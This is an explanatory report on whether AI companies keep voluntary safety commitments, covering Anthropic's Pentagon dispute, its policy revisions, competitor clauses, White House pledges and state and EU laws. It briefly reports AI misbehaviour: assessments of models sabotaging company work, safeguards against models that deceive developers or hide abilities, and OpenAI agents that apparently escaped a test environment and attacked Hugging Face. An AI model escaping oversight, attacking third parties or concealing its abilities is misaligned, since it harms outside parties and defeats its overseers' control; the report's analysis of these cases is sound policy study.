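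The two judgments disagree about the government's motive but do not directly conflict on the law, because each interprets a different statute. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

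### Why Anthropic held out

Most of the cases about crawlers, opt-outs and privacy raise the worry that pressure for restraint will fade. In this case, the government was pressing Anthropic to give up a restraint, and rivals were offering to do the work without it. Anthropic's refusal is therefore evidence about how much opposing pressure a restraint can withstand, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep the same rules if customers, staff and the public stopped caring about them.

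The refusal counts against some explanations. A company trying to head off regulation would not start a dispute with the administration best placed to regulate it. A company that kept its restrictions only as long as its rivals did would have dropped them when xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon could also use another model for whatever Claude's terms forbade, which was a reason to give in, at least on surveillance. That leaves the possibility that Anthropic's leaders value the restrictions for their own sake. Anthropic told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

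But refusing also brought Anthropic a good deal of support, which is itself an outside incentive. Those who filed briefs on its side in Washington include retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for caution, and giving in to a public ultimatum would have badly damaged that reputation. This goodwill probably wasn't worth billions of dollars in February, when Anthropic could not know how the public or the courts would react. Still, the publicity makes the case weaker evidence of what the company would do if an agency asked for the same concession in private.

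Anthropic had also narrowed its rules considerably before it refused to loosen them further. The two restrictions it kept covered uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want, so they would have cost the company little in sales if the Pentagon had kept tolerating them, as it did for almost two years. The expense came from being punished for keeping them. A company might well abandon a broad restriction, such as OpenAI's old ban on all military work, under far milder pressure, because a broad restriction costs it money even when nobody objects.

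Anthropic has kept its restrictions, but they now protect fewer people. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Whether the military uses AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons depends increasingly on American law, on policies that the defence secretary can rewrite, and on contracts with Anthropic's competitors that the public has mostly not seen.

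## Company safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

Unlike Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which cover models it already sells, a safety framework mostly covers models that nobody has built yet. The company promises that if a future model proves dangerous in a particular way, it will have certain safeguards ready before going any further. It gets credit for the promise immediately but may not have to keep it until years later, when rivals could be close behind.

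### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example, because the company has had to apply it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the rule to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls to keep thieves from copying the model.

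Suppose tests in March show that a new model can guide a biology graduate through most of the work, and the classifiers won't be ready until June. Under the policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause until the classifiers were ready, and a competitor could use those three months to win Anthropic's customers.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold that required ASL-3 safeguards. It treated the model as if it had and switched the safeguards on. Because they were ready, it did not need to pause. Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with making it build the classifiers used in those safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, that prompting this kind of work was one of their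 original goals. A company that has ruled out going past a certain point without protections has a strong reason to build them quickly, so the threat of a pause can be effective even if no pause ever happens.

### How the pause promise disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. A rival that was merely ahead, or somewhat less careful, would not have counted.

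Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. If it did lower them, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

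Anthropic also loosened some rules for reasons unrelated to competitors. When it reviewed its compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, and in version 2 it extended the deadline to six months, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. It reasoned that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to trick a model than to steal it. Both changes are defensible, though they made the written rules easier to meet.

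In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause promise entirely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The recommendations now include security strong enough to keep hostile governments from stealing a model.

GovAI points out that this reversed the starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Under version 3, it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place where version 2 would have kept the stronger ones. This is likely to happen often, since AI companies keep much of their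 safety work secret.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". For a model that could, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3 dropped both the threshold and this requirement two weeks later. Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which covers some of the same ground, so it wasn't simply trying to avoid scrutiny. Even so, when a company rewrites a rule just before it would apply, outsiders have little reason to rely on the replacement.

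### What Anthropic kept and what it added

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and commits to maintaining them, or something at least as strong, regardless of what other companies do. In that respect, the commitment is firmer than it was under version 2, when the footnote about competitors applied to everything.

Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, including for some models that the public can't use. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains dozens of pages on whether its models might sabotage the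 company's work, along with Claude's review of that assessment.

The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates. Some are easy to meet, such as launching research projects on unusually strong security, which Anthropic counted as achieved by 2 April because the projects had started. A more demanding goal was to build an internal method that could find ways round Anthropic's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and graded itself, but the outsiders' results gave it an external benchmark.

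Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and the changes don't all point the same way:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The model now has to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is a harder test than giving significant help. But the weapon need only be as bad as COVID-19, where version 3.0 had required damage "far beyond" it.
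- Version 3.4, in July, made Anthropic disclose when it has cut material from a public report. It also reduced the number of staff who must receive the full text, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

### The research threshold

Version 3's most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, two years' progress is equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

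By summer 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold. Its August report put the acceleration at less than double. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from the unpublished version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from July's models was low but said that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

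GovAI argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare thresholds, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic made the November declaration after removing those consequences, which is some evidence for GovAI's view. But a company selling shares also risks lawsuits if it hides a known danger from investors, and that risk may have mattered more. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

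The declaration commits Anthropic to measures including detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and further Risk Reports, but it doesn't commit the company to stop. If important material is removed from a report that covers a model meeting the threshold, an outside reviewer must see the full version. METR's experience suggests that the public may learn little from such a review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, which is a serious concern, but the cuts leave readers to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

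### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's first complaint was that its thresholds were ambiguous, and biology is the clearest example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

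Ambiguous test results are a good reason to design better thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy handled ambiguity by assuming the worst. The ambiguity mostly weakened Anthropic's ability to persuade others. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would push governments and rivals to act too, but it's hard to alarm anyone with an inconclusive test.

Washington was more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so Anthropic could no longer expect a government to require every company to accept the limits it had set for itself. GovAI agrees that the problem is real, but argues that if no company can solve it alone and only regulation can, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and his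 November essay proposes federal legislation.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that it could not meet some of the old requirements by itself. It cites a report in which the think tank RAND calls its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise SL5. But version 3 of its framework also moved SL4, one level down, into the recommendations. RAND's statement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible, so the argument for moving SL4 has to rest on cost and lost time.

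Anthropic's underlying argument is that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. The argument assumes that having Anthropic at the frontier does more good than harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". Anthropic could reply that the race would go on without it, which is probably true, though perhaps not at the same speed.

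### Whether it was ever a firm promise

Critics of the rewrite say, with some justification, that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound. The company's summary called the policy a public commitment, and in October 2023 one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. GovAI concludes that many people took the pause promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

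Defenders answer that the promise was always conditional. GovAI was less worried than others partly for this reason, and partly because it had never thought a pause likely. But a conditional promise still has some value. To use the footnote in version 2, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a particular competitor was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then make its case to the government. Under version 3, it can go ahead without reaching any conclusion about competitors, unless it relies on their risks to justify doing so. Karnofsky, as quoted by GovAI, says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

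The best defence of Anthropic's change is that it was honest. GovAI considers three options for the company if it reached a level of danger it couldn't guard against. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could admit in advance that it wouldn't pause, and publish more about the risks. GovAI prefers the third option, and Mowshowitz, as noted earlier, also gave the company some credit for breaking its word openly.

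That comparison omits a middle option. Anthropic could have kept its unconditional promise to pause if it lacked safeguards it was able to build, and dropped the promise only where success depended on others. Version 3 comes close to this for ASL-3, but, as GovAI notes, it doesn't specify whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it makes alone.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

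GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have both contained clauses about competitors, though the clauses differ considerably.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

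Google DeepMind's February 2025 version is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause doesn't specify what would have to happen before the company could forgo a safeguard, and it doesn't require the company to tell anyone.

| Policy | What competitors have to do | What the company may or must do then |
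|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Scale up so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Reach a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and must press for government action |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Fail to adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, but must announce this and stay more protective |
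| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Show that they have catastrophic risk under control | Must match them, and delay its most capable models until it can |

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, so its silence is decent evidence that it hasn't used the clause. Google DeepMind's silence is much weaker evidence, because its clause would let it hold back safeguards without announcing it.

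The more important reason for the silence is that a company can change its framework without invoking its competitor clause. Anthropic's version 2 allowed it to relax its safeguards if it could point to a careless competitor. Instead of waiting for one, Anthropic rewrote the policy, which needed only its own board's approval after consulting the Trust. OpenAI could also avoid the conditions in its clause by amending its framework. Since a company that wants to retreat has little reason to use its clause, anyone watching for a retreat should compare successive versions of each policy.

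GovAI worried in March that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. No clear public case of this has emerged. The fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noted came as legal deadlines approached, so they are weak evidence of what developers would have done voluntarily. Other companies may also have had nothing new to copy, since Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic did.

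### What could start or stop a general retreat

Suppose each of five companies has privately decided how many of the others must weaken their safeguards before it does the same. If the answers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first company weakens its safeguards, the second follows, then the third, until all five have done so. If the second company's answer is 2 instead of 1, the first company weakens its safeguards and nobody follows. An outsider who saw only that four companies had kept their safeguards could easily mistake this for strong commitment across the industry, even though the last three would have weakened theirs if the second company had.

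Anthropic's rewrite didn't set off such a chain, but it was a mild test. Anthropic kept its existing protections and gave up only promises about the future, so it gained no immediate advantage that competitors had to match. A company that switched off working safeguards to release a model sooner would put the others under much more pressure.

Secrecy could cause a retreat even if every company wanted to be as careful as the rest. Say two companies both have safeguards worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and each can see only 90% of what the other does. Each concludes that its competitor is at 7.2 and lowers its own safeguards to match. If they repeat this five times, both end up at

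8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7

although neither ever meant to fall behind the other. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would help here, provided the margin was large enough. A company that aimed for 20% more than it could see would set its target at 8 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 8.6 and have no reason to cut anything.

Better information would also help, because companies could see more of what their competitors are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Measures like these could make version 3's promise to match careful competitors more than a formality. For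 that promise to apply at present, Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about every competitor with a comparable model, which it has no obvious way to get.

Version 3 also commits Anthropic, if it has a clear lead, to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that they are safe or no longer believes its lead is significant. That commitment can't last long, because the delay itself uses up the lead. A company four months ahead could wait about four months before the duty expired, even if the model was no safer by then.

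The clause may not apply when several companies are close together. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it's hard for any of them to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The policy therefore probably didn't require the delay Amodei announced in November. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

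The same essay announced other restraints. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making models more capable. None of this is in the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current, although Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time.

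For now, Anthropic is holding back more than its written policy requires, without asking its rivals to do so first. Stopping a wider retreat from safety commitments would require some company to keep its restraints while others loosened theirs. But because the policy doesn't require Anthropic's new restraints, the company could end them without amending it. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but the policy contains no test for deciding when that point has come.

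## Promises made to governments, and laws that make promises binding

Anthropic could drop its pause promise without any outsider's consent. When a company makes a promise to a government, the government can at least ask what became of it. The White House lost interest in such promises in January 2025, when a new president took office, and a company could then do less than it had promised and expect no complaint from the White House. A year later, a California law began to turn some of the same promises into duties, and the state could fine a company for breaking rules the company had written for itself.

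### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

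The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used public evidence to score the 16 companies on each. The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

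The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly don't develop models, and describing defences in detail helps attackers, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its models unprotected. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its defences without helping attackers much.

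High scores can also mislead. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, mainly because companies that make no sound or image models got full marks automatically.

The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the scorers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If they are right, the scores partly measure what these companies would have done without being asked.

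The scorers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Twenty days later President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which also lay behind the DNA-screening framework. The revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The pledges were older than the order and separate from it, so they formally stayed in place. The scores are therefore a baseline, and someone would have to score the same companies on the same indicators again to find out whether the pledges lasted.

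The companies also intended to follow the pledges only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California's law now covers public reporting on risks but not rewards for finding flaws, so a company could argue that its promise to report publicly has ended as planned.

### What companies did after Washington stopped asking

A second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The deadline fell three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, which makes it a useful test of whether companies keep such promises when legal pressure eases. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft.

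Several American companies kept a promise about safety just after their own government had stopped caring about it. But the promise was easy to keep, and other governments were still watching. Not every signatory kept it. GovAI counted 12 companies with frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none.

Sharing information with the government is a better test of conduct. The White House scorers gave credit for this only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a more commercial mission. Both companies kept working with it, and in September 2025 they described weaknesses that its testers had helped them find. They had other reasons to continue, since government experts were improving their products for free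 and both companies wanted federal customers.

Companies' record on publishing safety reports looks worse at first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

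OpenAI had an even longer delay under Biden. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the safety report on 8 August, 87 days later. The lapses of 2025 are therefore at least as consistent with companies rushing to release models as with companies responding to weaker pressure from the White House after the change of government.

The only large set of before-and-after figures comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall may reflect companies disclosing less once a government stops asking, but it may also reflect changes to the index between 2024 and 2025. The team rewrote many of the indicators and added new topics, such as how companies monitor a model after release. It also scored some secretive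 companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team had to gather the evidence itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

The results for individual companies are more useful than the average, because only some of the companies had made promises to the White House.

| Company | Signed the White House pledges | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
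|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | −5 |
| Google | Yes | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | −29 |
| Mistral | No | −37 |

The French company Mistral's score fell the most, while three signatories' scores hardly changed. This suggests that Washington's loss of interest was not the main cause, since it should have affected the signatories most and Mistral very little. IBM, another signatory, scored 95, ten points above the highest score in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much each company cares about it.

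Changes in the indicators can't explain every decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it no longer did. However, AI21 had made no promises to the White House, so its decline isn't evidence that companies broke theirs.

None of this evidence shows a sharp drop in restraint that began in January 2025. The more likely explanation seems to be that the pledges had asked for little that the leading companies weren't already doing, and nobody had enforced them, so their sponsor's departure gave companies little reason to act differently. The companies may instead have internalised the pledges.

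### Three laws that turn frameworks into duties

California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, was much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, in the words of Morrison Foerster, and to review that framework at least once a year. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

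Suppose a company's framework promises a certain test before every major release. Skipping the test risked embarrassment in 2025, but since 1 January 2026 it has also risked a fine of up to $1 million per violation under a California law, according to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*. The company can still lawfully drop the test for its next model if it amends the framework and publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

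New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes to bring it closer to SB 53. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice has a safety chapter on how to do so. A developer that signs the chapter has to define levels of risk, decide in advance which it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

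| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Scope | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's | Models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
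| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe Europe up to 3% of that, or $600 million. One violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. The California fine alone would hardly influence a decision about a major release, but a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might, because customers, investors and other plaintiffs would read it.

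All three laws use the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide to which models are dangerous. This guide becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a company that did so could avoid a legal duty without making its models any safer.

### Whether binding promises become smaller

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company takes on more legal risk if its framework commits to a specific test by a specific date than if it promises "appropriate" testing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the law's minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

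The two companies whose documents are easiest to compare each wrote a second framework rather than simply shortening the first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for SB 53, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic called it the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. It is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the European Code, while the older Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices that go beyond the law.

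This arrangement could let a company keep promising a great deal while being legally bound to much less. There are also innocent reasons for it. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and OpenAI points out that its voluntary framework doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A company may also want to revise its policy quickly as it learns more, without having a lawyer check each sentence. The documents alone don't show which motive mattered more, but either way the most ambitious promises are now the hardest to enforce.

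When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. Fifty-four days after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause promise from its voluntary policy. It did so publicly, as it had predicted, but the law gave nobody the power to object.

The new European duties broadened OpenAI's written commitments in one respect. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, and the subject reappears in the Frontier Governance Framework. So far, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has defined no risk levels for manipulation, although it has for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds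 "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment".

It is much harder to find conduct that changed because of the laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that the company and many other developers already followed. Such a law is unlikely to change much at the leading companies when it takes effect. It would be useful later, if one of them wanted to abandon those practices, or at less careful companies that had never adopted them.

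### The first alleged breach

The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

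OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods, as it explained in the safety report released with the model. According to OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nolan also quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

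Whoever is right, a legal duty can make vague writing useful to a company. When the framework was purely voluntary, vague sentences mainly made it less informative, but now they can also be a defence against a fine. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and if they treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would gain much less from being vague. Until a court rules on the point, they have little reason to be precise.

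In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had put the required safeguards in place, this time for models used inside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then, in late September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026).

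In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and building models that put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these claims.

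The complaint first cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because California's unfair-competition statute lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. But even without an AI law, companies were never entirely free to break voluntary promises, because a state can allege deception if a company tells the public that it takes a precaution and doesn't. That legal risk comes from having made the statement, which gives a cautious company one more reason to say less.

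OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. DuPont had similarly mixed motives for supporting a ban on CFCs, and the ban did a good deal of good.

### Whether Congress will override the state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws on the same subject. If it pre-empted SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, American safety frameworks would become voluntary again.

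In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Most of the 2026 proposals offer something in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A September draft from Senate negotiators was tougher on companies.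 Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would also override state laws, but would give AI developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

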